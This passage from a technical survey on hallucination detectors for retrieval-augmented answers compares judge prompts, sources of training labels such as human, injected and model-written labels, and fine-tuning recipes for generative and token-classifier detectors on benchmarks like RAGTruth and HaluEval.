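The wording of the prompt can matter a lot for untrained judges. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with three prompts. The first, written by hand, contains criteria for what counts as a hallucination and an instruction to think step by step before giving a verdict. The second adds three examples chosen at random from those the judge had previously got wrong. The third is the second prompt after revision by an automatic prompt-improvement tool from Anthropic. The results on RAGTruth question answering were as follows.

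| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Response-level F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 0.482 | 0.856 | 0.617 |
| With three examples | 0.490 | 0.875 | 0.628 |
| Automatically optimised | 0.373 | 0.963 | 0.538 |

The examples made almost no difference. The test set has roughly 160 faulty answers, so the rise in recall amounts to catching about three more of them. The optimised prompt had a much larger effect. It made the judge more likely to call an answer faulty, which isn't quite the same as making it worse at telling good answers from bad. The share of faulty answers it missed fell from 14% to 4%, while false alarms rose by about three quarters. Someone who screens medical advice might prefer the optimised prompt despite its lower F1.

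The effect also depended on the dataset. On HaluEval, whose errors come from a model told to make them, the optimised prompt had the highest F1 of the three (0.843, against 0.825 for the hand-written one). Its F1 was 0.024 lower on TRIVIA+ and 0.006 lower on Dolly, a small set of answers to web questions.

These differences matter when comparing prompted judges with trained detectors. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.671 on RAGTruth question answering, 0.043 above the best of the three prompts. The best and worst prompts differed by 0.090, so a researcher could double or triple the apparent benefit of training by choosing a poor prompt for the judge. Niu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.456 for GPT-4-turbo on this task (the precision and recall they give work out to 0.486). Their prompt may explain part of the gap between this score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's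 0.617, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a newer model, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

Wording probably matters less after training, because instructions that are identical in every example can't help the detector tell examples apart, and the labels convey the annotators' rule in much more detail than a paragraph of definitions does. The coding examples fit this expectation, since the trained detector overcame a definition that was wrong for new code. But a trained detector may rely on the exact form of its input, so a change that a person would hardly notice could make it less accurate. Lynx's developers recommend running it with the prompt they used for fine-tuning.

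There is little direct evidence on trained detectors. Sardana found that HHEM performed better when the question was added to the context, but gives no figures for the improvement. The finding makes sense because a short answer like "1863" is not a claim without the question. However, adding the question changes the information the detector receives, which is a bigger change than rewording an instruction. Putting it in the context also removes the protection that Lynx's template has against false assumptions in the question.

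Detectors trained with the same prompt can still perform very differently. Yamada and Arase used the RAGTruth prompt to train Llama-3.1-8B, which reached a span F1 of 39.8 on question answering and 47.6 on summaries. Niu and colleagues' Llama-2-13B detector scored 58.2 and 38.8. Yamada and Arase left out the restaurant overviews and set some examples aside for tuning, so they had 7,992 training examples, about half as many as Niu and colleagues. The base model and the training data could each explain the gaps in scores, but the prompt can't because it was the same for both detectors.

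Isolating the effect of wording would require training the same model twice on the same examples, changing only the template, and then testing each detector with both templates. If the instructions only signal which task to perform, the two detectors should score about the same with their own templates. Any drop in score when they swap templates would measure how much a detector depends on the exact prompt it was trained with.

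## Where the training labels come from

Writing the correct training output is easy once the unsupported spans in a response are known, but finding them is expensive. Developers have three ways to do it. They can pay people to mark *natural hallucinations*, the errors a model makes while trying to answer properly. They can deliberately insert an error into a correct answer, creating an *injected hallucination* whose position they already know. Or they can have another language model mark the response.

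Kovács and colleagues used all three sources of labels. About 10% of their 145,250 training examples come from RAGTruth, which has human labels, and 44% come from PsiloQA, which GPT-4o labelled. They made the other 46% by injection, leaving half of those answers unaltered as clean examples.

### Human labels and their price

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) estimates that the span labels for RAGTruth's question-answering part cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents per response. This is probably too low. At $25 an hour, $3,000 pays for 120 hours, or 36 seconds for each of the two readings that every response received. For the fact-checking model *MiniCheck* (2024), researchers took about 100 seconds to judge a single claim against a document of under 200 words. At that pace, RAGTruth's labels would have cost over $8,000, though its annotators saved some time by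 seeing all six responses to a question on one page.

Human annotators can mark individual words, and they mark errors that models really make. Their typical mistake is to miss errors, as later re-annotations of RAGTruth suggest. Having more annotators read each response would help but cost more.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces TRIVIA+, which takes its questions and source texts from five existing datasets. Its developers collected answers from Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and a commercial model that they could not name for legal reasons. Most answers to such questions are correct, so labelling a random sample would have spent much of the budget on answers without errors. The developers instead ran the commercial model first and kept only the questions where its answer shared very few words with the known right answer. The final answers are unaltered model output,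 and about 35% contain an error. The filter may favour blatant errors, because an answer with one wrong digit shares most of its words with the right one, but the developers found that detectors performed about equally well at different levels of overlap.

For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. The developers then removed the least reliable annotators, using a statistical model that estimates each person's error rate from their disagreements with others. Three people labelled each of the remaining answers. The finished dataset has 3,224 labelled answers, fewer than a fifth as many as RAGTruth, with labels for sentences rather than spans. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

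Human span labels are scarce. In June 2026, *CORTEX* (2026) described RAGTruth as the only known public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to score a detector token by token.

### Injecting an error, step by step

The pipeline of Kovács and colleagues starts from a correct answer that the context supports. For code, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub and the changes that fixed them. Each fix serves as the correct answer and is presented as a whole function, a fragment or an instruction for editing a file. For the other kinds of source, a Qwen model wrote the answers from the evidence, so a few answers treated as correct may contain unintended errors.

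A second step introduces the error. A model (Gemma 4 31B for code, Qwen for the rest) receives the answer, the context and the type of error wanted. It must propose one or two small replacements and leave everything else as it is. Suppose the answer contains this line, which uses a real method of the PyTorch library:

`torch.cuda.set_device(gpu)`

For a fabricated reference, the model might return:

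`{"changes": [{"original": "set_device", "hallucinated": "set_active_device", "explanation": "..."}]}`

An ordinary program then finds `set_device` at characters 12 to 21 of the line, swaps in the invented name and records characters 12 to 28 as the unsupported span. The main advantage of injection is that nobody has to compare two versions of the answer or decide where the error begins. The label is exact to the character and takes only computing time to produce.

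The program discards an edit if

- the original words do not occur exactly once in the answer,
- the replacement changes nothing,
- the altered text makes up too much of the answer (the prompt sets a limit of 30%),
- the invented name occurs somewhere in the evidence, or
- the new text contains a hint such as the word "incorrect".

An average code answer is about 1,800 characters long, so the 17 characters of `set_active_device` are only about 1% of the text and would easily pass. If the answer called `set_device` twice, the program would discard the edit. Only about half of the attempted code edits pass these checks.

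Correct code often calls methods defined in files outside the context, and a detector cannot tell such a method from an invented one. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions to the context, taking them from the repository as it stood before the fix. For outside libraries, they added descriptions from a documentation index.

The pipeline produced 74,285 examples, of which 37,145 contain an injected error. The researchers examined all 2,038 code examples intended for testing and kept 2,015. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first flagged possible problems, and the researchers made the final decisions. They changed the labels of five examples from faulty to clean. Of 44 disputed injected errors, they judged 41 to be real errors. So the automatic labels seem mostly right about whether an error is present, at least for code. No one reviewed the training examples or the other test sets in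 this way.

The checks also make the errors more regular than natural ones. A model that hallucinates `set_active_device` would presumably call it wherever the code has to select a device, but the uniqueness rule means that a replaced name is normally wrong in only one place.

### Traces that give an error away

A bigger worry about injection is that the errors may carry traces of how they were made, which is a form of label leakage. A detector that relied on these traces would score very well on a test set made the same way but do badly on natural errors.

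HaluEval is the usual example. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a supporting text, and told it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. In one of their examples, "U.S. Highway 60" became "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each question under different instructions and then chose the more convincing one. This produced 10,000 wrong answers to questions, plus 10,000 wrong dialogue replies and 10,000 wrong summaries. (HaluEval also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled, 19.5% of which contained a hallucination.)

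The right answers came from an existing dataset and the wrong ones from ChatGPT, so an answer's source determines its label. The right answers shown in the paper are short phrases like "Conservative", but the wrong ones can be longer. For example, *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question about which city two skyscrapers are in, and the wrong answer is a complete sentence that places both buildings in Albany. If that pattern is common, a detector could score well by flagging complete sentences.

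*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on HaluEval and on two sets of natural errors, and tested each version on the same kind of data.

| | HaluEval (questions) | RAGTruth (questions) | TRIVIA+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | Written on request | Natural | Natural |
| Median length of context, in characters | 321 | About 1,200 | About 2,800 |
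| Share of faulty answers in the test set | 50% | About 18% | About 35% |
| F1 from flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| F1 of the fine-tuned detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Accuracy of the fine-tuned detector | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.727 |

Traces are not the only possible cause of this large gap. HaluEval's contexts are much shorter, its errors are more common (which raises F1), and it has more training examples. Its labels also do not depend on annotators' judgement. On TRIVIA+, the researchers dropped the longest 16% of the training examples because they did not fit. They also chose the detector's cutoff on the test data, which inflates all three scores a little.

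Still, I find it hard to explain a score of 0.996 on HaluEval unless the detector picked up traces of ChatGPT's style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, reached only 0.825, and a strong general model should have come close to a perfect score if the benchmark were just easy. Some of HaluEval's labels are also probably wrong, since a model told to write a wrong answer will sometimes write a correct one. A detector would agree with those labels if it recognized ChatGPT's style, but not if it checked the answers against the source.

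*PARALLAX* (2026) measured surface traces more directly, with a baseline that uses only the wording of the answers. On benchmarks with prepared right and wrong answers, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The study was about detectors that read a model's internal activity, not fine-tuned ones, but any detector that sees the wording could use the same clues. Earlier, in machine translation, *HalOmi* (2023) compared natural errors with errors from a deliberately disturbed model, and similarly warned that conclusions about detection methods would probably not carry over from one to the other.

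Natural errors can carry clues too. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, the share of faulty answers ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A detector could learn to flag any answer that resembles Llama-2-7B's writing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns similarly about the differences between RAGTruth's tasks. These clues are much weaker than HaluEval's, because about half of Llama-2-7B's answers have no errors, but they would be useless or misleading with a newer model.

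### Ways to avoid traces

The simplest remedy is to change less. Lynx learned from 2,400 examples, 600 from each of four datasets, and half of them had an altered answer. Ravi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a version that differed as little as possible from the right answer while conflicting with the source. One article in their benchmark, which they made by the same method, describes an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest, and the altered answer is "Rams". Both teams are in the article, and the wrong answer is as short as the right one, so a detector has to compare the distances. Human checkers agreed with the labels for 94% of 200 benchmark examples. GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning that Lynx learned to produce, and it wrote this as a justification for a label that was already fixed.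 (Patronus AI has since retired Lynx as a product, according to Patronus AI's *Research paper* page.)

Another remedy is to match the style of the invented errors to that of the clean text. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) does this and then selects the most plausible candidate. It reports that detectors trained on the resulting data also worked on other tasks, generating models and error patterns.

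*MiniCheck* changes the source instead of the claim. One of its two methods starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences and therefore supports the claim. To make an unsupported example, it rewrites the document without one of the sentences, so that one fact loses its support. The same claim then appears with both labels, so its wording can't reveal the label. The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, a program deletes sentences from the passage one at a time, and a model checks which facts in the summary still have support.

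This approach is elegant, but its labels are less reliable than those from a well-placed edit. Three of the researchers judged 80 of the examples and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched their final verdicts 80% of the time for the first method and 78% for the second, while the individual researchers averaged 85% and 88%. Each MiniCheck example also has a verdict on one claim but no marked span, so the examples could not be used to train a detector to quote the faulty words.

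The researchers compared this data with a simpler alternative, in which GPT-4 injected errors into summary sentences. They trained the same model separately on 7,000 examples of each kind. On test examples from the first method, which require combining two sentences, the model trained on injected errors did worse than guessing. This suggests that detectors learn little about combining information across sentences from errors visible in a single phrase, though it doesn't show that injection is a poor method in general.

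There is also some evidence in favour of injection. *HalluPeer* (2026), which studies errors in reviews of scientific papers, trained detectors only on errors injected by Qwen3-32B, then tested them on errors injected by a Mistral model and a Llama model. On the first of three tasks, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had evidently not learned a quirk specific to Qwen. They could still have learned a trace that all three models leave, because the injection procedure was the same.

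A test on natural errors is more informative. The HalluPeer researchers checked 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 hallucinations. One detector trained on injected errors caught all 20, so at least some of what it learned applied to natural errors. But it also flagged 22.1% of the clean text. If each of the 20 was in a separate review, that comes to about 250 false alarms, and an editor would have to read nearly 14 flagged reviews for each real hallucination.

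### Labels written by another model

Rykov and colleagues built PsiloQA to collect natural errors without paying for human labels. They had GPT-4o write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages, then gave the questions to 24 other models without the passages. The models had to answer from memory and made many mistakes. GPT-4o compared each response with the passage and its own answer, and tagged the words that conflicted. After filtering, 63,792 training examples remained, about 50,000 of them with exactly one tagged span. Belikova and Rykov call such data semi-natural, because the errors are genuine but the designers set up the conditions for them.

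The labelling cost $535, less than one cent per response. (The paper says that PsiloQA is over 17 times cheaper than RAGTruth's question-answering part. By its own figures, the total is between five and six times lower and the cost per response is more than 60 times lower.)

Three people marked the hallucinations in 100 of the English test responses to check the quality of GPT-4o's labels. The measure of agreement was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both parties marked divided by the number that either marked. Pairs of people averaged 76.8 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 71.0 against the combined markings of all three, so it agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with each other.

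Such labels typically carry one model's biases through the whole dataset. GPT-4o wrote PsiloQA's questions, reference answers and labels, so any kind of claim it tends to misjudge will be mislabeled throughout. PsiloQA also lacks errors that come from misreading a passage, which matter for RAG, because the answering models were not given the passages. An error like the one in the ultrasound answer, which attached a range from the passage to the wrong claim, is therefore unlikely to appear in the dataset.

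*RAGognizer* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It gave four small models a source text with each question, but chose the questions so that the text answered only about half of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the tokens of all 18,492 responses.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested how much wrong labels matter by corrupting the training labels of TRIVIA+ in four ways and keeping the test labels clean. Three of the methods each changed 15% of the labels. Two of these used real disagreements between annotators. One adopted all the dissenting votes of particular annotators, as if those annotators had been badly trained, and the other adopted dissenting votes at random, as if nobody had checked the work. The third method flipped labels at random. The fourth replaced the labels with a language model's verdicts, which were right only 74.9% of the time.

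| Training labels | F1 of fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1 of a judge prompted with three examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| Votes of particular dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.692 |
| Random dissenting votes | 0.632 | 0.685 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.687 |
| A model's verdicts | 0.643 | Not tested |

The judge hardly changed, as expected, because it saw only three labelled examples. I am surprised by how little the fine-tuned detector's performance fell. A quarter of the model's verdicts were wrong, yet F1 dropped by only 0.020. With randomly flipped labels, accuracy even rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.732. The researchers chose a new cutoff on the test data for each detector, which may have hidden part of the damage. The detector also scored only 0.663 with good labels, so its score had less room to fall than a better detector's would.

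If the result holds elsewhere, cheap labels from a model are reasonable for training, where a few errors among thousands of examples have little effect. They are much less suitable for testing, given how much they inflated a prompted judge's score on TRIVIA+.

### How many examples, and which mixture

Developers have trained detectors on as few as 2,400 examples (Lynx) and as many as 145,250 (Kovács and colleagues). It isn't clear how many are enough, because none of the experiments described here varied only the number of examples, though two came fairly close.

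The first is from *MiniCheck*, which started with 21,000 examples from ANLI, an older dataset of text pairs in which one text may or may not follow from the other. It tested on ten datasets of human-labelled claims, mostly written by models, with no injected errors. A model trained on ANLI alone reached a balanced accuracy of 59.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, so guessing gives 50%. Adding 7,000 examples from one of the two new methods raised the score to 71.5% or 72.7%, depending on the method. Adding both sets raised it to 74.7%. The first 7,000 new examples helped far more than the second 7,000, even though the second set came from a different method and should have added some variety.

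Adding more ANLI examples barely helped. A model trained on the full set of 163,000 reached only 61.4%. But part of the new data's benefit came from setting a better cutoff. When the researchers tuned the cutoff separately for each test dataset, the model trained on ANLI alone rose to 69.1% and the full MiniCheck model to 75.1%, which narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 6.

In the second experiment, Rykov and colleagues trained a small multilingual token classifier on each PsiloQA language separately and then on all 14 together. Adding the other languages raised IoU from 39.7 to 55.0 for German, which has only about 1,500 examples. For English, which has nearly 23,000, IoU fell slightly, from 72.1 to 70.7. On data like this, 1,500 examples seem to be too few, while with 23,000 there may be little to gain from adding other languages. This is only a rough guide, because the languages differ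 in other ways too.

Rykov and colleagues also trained the same classifier on human labels (the question-answering part of RAGTruth), on model labels (the English part of PsiloQA) and on both together. They compared the three versions on FAVA-Bench, Mu-SHROOM and HalluEntity, a set of biographies written by ChatGPT.

| Test set | IoU after training on RAGTruth | On PsiloQA | On both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
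| FAVA-Bench | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| HalluEntity | 28.1 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 40.3 | 58.5 | 55.9 |

Adding RAGTruth's human labels to PsiloQA lowered the score on two of the three test sets and barely changed it on the third. The two datasets differ in more than who labelled them, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels are better than people's. PsiloQA supplied more than four times as many English examples, and it closely resembles Mu-SHROOM because Rykov and colleagues deliberately used the same answering models. RAGTruth's errors come from models that were given the source text, and none of the three test sets covers that situation.

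There is little evidence on combining natural and injected errors, the mixture that matters most for injection. Kovács and colleagues trained a detector on both but did not train a version on either type alone, so their results do not show how much each type contributed. Their detector scored a response-level F1 of 0.974 on injected errors in Wikipedia answers and 0.818 on RAGTruth. The Mistral-7B experiment showed the same pattern, but in both cases the test sets differ in how common errors are.

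A detector trained only on synthetic data can do reasonably well when tested against human labels. Mo, Vorontsov and Zang (2025) entered such a detector in 13 of the 14 languages of the Mu-SHROOM competition and came tenth on average among 41 teams (*Team Cantharellus at SemEval-2025 Task 3*). A useful next experiment would fix the total number of training examples and vary the share of natural ones from none to all. The test set would contain natural errors from models that produced none of the training data.

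## Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Most developers train detectors on labelled examples by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which teaches a model to reproduce the correct output for each example. Generative detectors, which output text, and token classifiers, which output one label per token, are both trained this way. The ultrasound answer from RAGTruth, in which annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", can be a training example for either.

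### One example in a generative detector

A program first fills the prompt template and writes the correct output, a JSON list that quotes the marked words. The model reads the prompt and the correct output as one sequence of tokens, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *loss* is a number that is high when the model gives the correct tokens little probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

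L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here x is the prompt, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the correct output, and θ is the weights being trained. p_θ(y_t | …) is the probability the model assigns to the correct token y_t given the prompt and all the correct tokens before it. The logarithm is natural. The sum covers only the output tokens, so the loss doesn't include predictions of the passages or the answer in the prompt.

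Few of these tokens are hard to predict. Everything up to the opening bracket is the same in every example. Then the model has to choose between closing the list and starting a quotation. If it gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.2, that token adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. Next, the model has to choose where the quotation starts. After "between", it mostly has to copy until it reaches "pictures" and stops.

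Cross-entropy and span-level F1 measure slightly different things. A quotation that started at "20" and ran to the end would have a character F1 of 0.93, because it would miss only one word. But the loss treats "20" as a wrong token, just as it would a word from an unrelated sentence. Reinforcement learning, the subject of the next section, can score the finished list instead of each token.

Once the loss is computed, an optimiser works out how each weight affects it and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and an epoch is one pass through the training examples. Niu and colleagues trained their detector for one epoch, so they used each RAGTruth training example only once.

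The small set of weights that LoRA adds consists of two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W that it adapts. The model then computes with

W + (α/r) × BA

where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the addition. Kovács and colleagues used r = 32 and α = 64, which doubles the product BA. If W had 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it would contain 4 million weights, while B and A together would have only 128,000.

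During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. After training, it has only its own output to continue from, so it writes one token, adds it to the input and predicts the next. It can therefore miss a span that it has learned to copy perfectly. For example, it might give the quotation mark that opens the ultrasound span a probability of 0.45 and the closing bracket 0.55. A program that always takes the most likely token will then return an empty list. If the detector does start the quotation, the program finds the quoted words in the answer.

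### The same example in a token classifier

Kovács and Recski built LettuceDetect on ModernBERT, an encoder that produces a list of numbers for each input token rather than generating text. It reads in both directions, so its numbers for "20" can reflect the words "best pictures" later in the line. The input is the passages, the question and the answer, separated by special tokens. A small added layer turns each token's numbers into a probability that the token is unsupported.

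Each token of the ultrasound answer has the label 1 if it lies inside the annotated span and 0 if it does not. Tokens in the question and passages have no label. The loss is again cross-entropy, now with two possible outcomes:

L(θ) = −(1/|R|) × Σ [z_t log q_t + (1 − z_t) log(1 − q_t)], summed over the tokens t in R

R is the set of response tokens, and |R| is their number. z_t is the label of token t, and q_t is the model's predicted probability that the token is "unsupported". The loss has no terms for the passage tokens, but the passages affect the q_t, so training still improves how the model reads them.

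Most labels are 0. In the RAGTruth answers and summaries that Yamada and Arase used for training, only 5.9% of the characters were unsupported. A classifier that labeled everything supported would be right about 94% of the time and find no errors. Kovács and Recski chose between saved versions of their model by token-level F1, which does not reward labeling everything supported. They do not say which examples they used for this, and RAGTruth has no official development set. If they used the test examples, that would inflate the published scores a little.

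A program produces spans by marking every answer token whose probability exceeds 0.5 and joining neighbouring marked tokens. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 to "of" and "pregnancy", 0.6 to "between", "weeks", "for" and "the", and at least 0.8 to the other five words. The program then marks nine of the eleven words, but it would mark all eleven at a threshold of 0.4 and only five at 0.7.

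| Threshold | Marked words | Character F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | "20 and 32"; "best pictures" | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | "between 20 and 32 weeks"; "for the best pictures" | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | The whole annotated span | 1.00 |

A threshold of 0.4 looks best here, but across a whole dataset it would also flag more correct words as hallucinated. Developers can use held-out examples to weigh this trade-off. Yamada and Arase used 1,000 to choose the threshold for their encoder-based detector.

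Older encoders were poorly suited to this job because they could not process enough text. The original BERT accepts 512 tokens, but the median RAGTruth example has 741. The longest has 2,632, which fits within the 4,096 that Kovács and Recski allowed. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports that LettuceDetect now supports seven languages through the encoder EuroBERT, and trains further versions for Danish and Icelandic.

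### Four recipes

Kovács and colleagues trained both a generative detector, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, and a token classifier, LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base. The table sets their recipes beside the two earlier ones.

| | RAGTruth detector | LettuceDetect-large | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Generative | Token classifier | Generative | Token classifier |
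| Base model | Llama-2-13B | ModernBERT-large | Qwen3.5-2B | mmBERT-base |
| Size | 13 billion weights | 396 million | 2 billion | 307 million |
| Method | All weights | All weights | LoRA, rank 32 | All weights |
| Training data | RAGTruth | RAGTruth | 145,250 mixed examples | The same 145,250 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Epochs | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Examples per update | Not stated | 8 | 32 | 32 |
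| Longest input, in tokens | Not stated | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8,192 |

The learning rate for LoRA is ten times the rate for Llama-2-13B. This is normal because the added matrices start with no effect on the model and need to change more during training. With 32 examples per update, two epochs take about 9,100 updates. The learning rate rises during the first 3% of these updates and then declines.

This training does not need a large computing cluster. Niu and colleagues used four A100 GPUs, a common data-centre chip, and Kovács and Recski used one. The three papers do not compare different learning rates or numbers of epochs, so the settings they report worked but may not be the best.

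### Which design locates errors better

The merged training set allows a fairly direct comparison, because Kovács and colleagues trained both designs on it and tested them on the same examples. They also trained a second generative detector from LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with eight billion weights that uses only about one billion for any given token. These are the span-level F1 scores:

| Test examples | Qwen-2B (generative) | LFM-8B (generative) | mmBERT-base (classifier) |
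| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.689 | 0.650 | 0.642 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | 0.557 | 0.528 |
| PsiloQA | 0.732 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Code | 0.602 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.692 | 0.588 |
| Scientific papers | 0.749 | 0.670 | 0.579 |
| Software documentation | 0.866 | 0.804 | 0.751 |
| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.708 |

The Qwen detector beats the classifier on every source, but it is also more than six times as large and accepts inputs four times as long. On RAGTruth, every example fits into either model, so input length cannot explain the gap, though size could. The base model also matters, since the two generative detectors differ by 0.039 overall despite having the same prompt and training data. The gap between Qwen and the classifier is not much larger, at 0.047. On code, the LFM detector does no better than the classifier.

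Part of the gap on code may come from the threshold. The classifier's precision there is 0.619, slightly above the Qwen detector's 0.596, but its recall is 0.430 against 0.609. A lower threshold would mark more tokens and might catch some of the errors it misses. Kovács and colleagues report the classifier at a single setting, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain at a lower threshold.

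Ivanov and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ToolHACE.

| Detector trained on ToolHACE | Average span-level F1 | Average response-level F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B (generative) | 79.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (generative) | 76.1 | 93.4 |
| ModernBERT-large (classifier) | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| ModernBERT-base (classifier) | 65.5 | 94.6 |

Model size looks like a weaker explanation here. The smaller Qwen model has only about twice as many weights as ModernBERT-large but scores 11 points higher at span level, and ModernBERT-large does slightly worse than the smaller ModernBERT. All four models score nearly the same at response level, so the classifiers can evidently detect when a response contains an error.

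The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the span-level difference. ToolHACE requires an overlap above 0.75 and the right type of error. Under the overlap rule, a classifier that dropped "of pregnancy" from the ultrasound span would get no credit, because neither remaining piece covers half of the annotated words. A generative detector quotes one unbroken string, so it does not leave such gaps. Filling gaps of one or two words before scoring would easily test this explanation.

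Other results on RAGTruth favour the generative design less clearly. LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth alone, has a span-level F1 of 0.589, slightly above the Qwen detector's 0.574, though it is a fifth of the size. At response level the Qwen detector leads, with 0.818 to 0.792. Yamada and Arase's Llama-3.1-8B detector is about 0.25 behind LettuceDetect-large in span-level F1 on question answering and 0.03 ahead on summaries. However, the Llama detector had much less training data, so this compares the two systems more than their designs.

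This evidence favors a generative detector for accurate spans when the training data is varied or the scoring is strict. For RAGTruth alone, a well-trained classifier with 400 million weights can match much larger generative models. A cleaner test would compare a generative model with an encoder classifier of the same size and input limit, and tune the classifier's threshold on held-out data.

### Thresholds, speed and cost

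Like HHEM's graded scores, a classifier's probabilities let users choose how cautious the detector should be, but for each token. A developer with access to a generative detector's probabilities could in principle do something similar at the token that opens or closes the list. That would adjust the verdict but not give the same control over where each span starts and stops.

Classifiers are also fast because they label all the tokens in one pass. Kovács and Recski report 30 to 60 examples a second on a single GPU. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured a token-level detector on an A100 at 53 milliseconds per example for the base size and 81 for the large size, or about 19 and 12 examples a second.

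A generative detector runs once for each token it writes, so its speed depends heavily on whether it reasons first. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) timed two detectors that reason first, each with four billion weights, while 32 requests ran at once. One averaged 751 tokens and 254 milliseconds per example, and the other averaged 1,250 tokens and 478 milliseconds. A model of that size cannot write 751 tokens in a quarter of a second, so these times are presumably the total time divided by the number of examples, which would mean about two to four examples a second. The classifiers appear to be at least several times faster, though the hardware may differ. A generative detector that writes only the list should fall in between, because an empty list is only a few tokens long.

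An encoder can still be slow. Yamada and Arase's own detector hides one word piece of the response at a time and checks whether that piece can be predicted from the source. It rereads the whole input for every word piece, which takes a lot of computation for long answers.

### Categories, descriptions and reasons

Generative detectors can write anything that appears in their training outputs, including error types. To name types with their classifier, Kovács and colleagues added a component that compares each span with written descriptions of the categories. Given the correct spans, this component chose the right category 82% of the time and the right subcategory 64%. With the classifier's own spans, the span-level F1 with correct categories was 0.461, compared with 0.585 for the generative detector.

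A classifier can also learn several error labels per token, as the ToolHACE classifiers evidently did, but it cannot mark an error that corresponds to no words in the text, such as an omission. On ToolHACE, the Qwen3.5-2B detector reached an F1 of 93.3 for omissions by writing the error type with no span, while the ModernBERT detectors could not report them.

RAG-HAT, a system that Song, Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, uses this freedom to explain hallucinations. Its detector, based on Llama-3-8B, learns to write a label and a detailed description of each hallucination it finds. For the ultrasound answer, the description might be "the passage gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures, but the answer gives 20 to 32". An editor or another model could use that description to correct the answer without rereading the passages.

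Kovács and Recski list RAG-HAT's response-level F1 on RAGTruth as 83.9, against 78.7 for the Llama-2-13B detector. Recall is almost the same (80.8% and 80.7%), so the improvement comes from precision, which rises from 76.9% to 87.3%. Writing a description might help a detector avoid false alarms, because it is harder to describe a conflict that does not exist. But RAG-HAT also started from a newer base model, so we can't tell from these scores how much each change contributed. Song and colleagues did not report a span-level score.

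Training on reasoning requires written reasoning for each example, which human annotators rarely supply. Dong and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash attempt 5,090 RAGTruth training examples several times each and kept the attempts whose spans best matched the annotations. Their SFT baseline, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 84.7 at response level, slightly above RAG-HAT. Its span-level F1 was 58.7, up from 43.6 before training and almost identical to LettuceDetect-large's 58.9.

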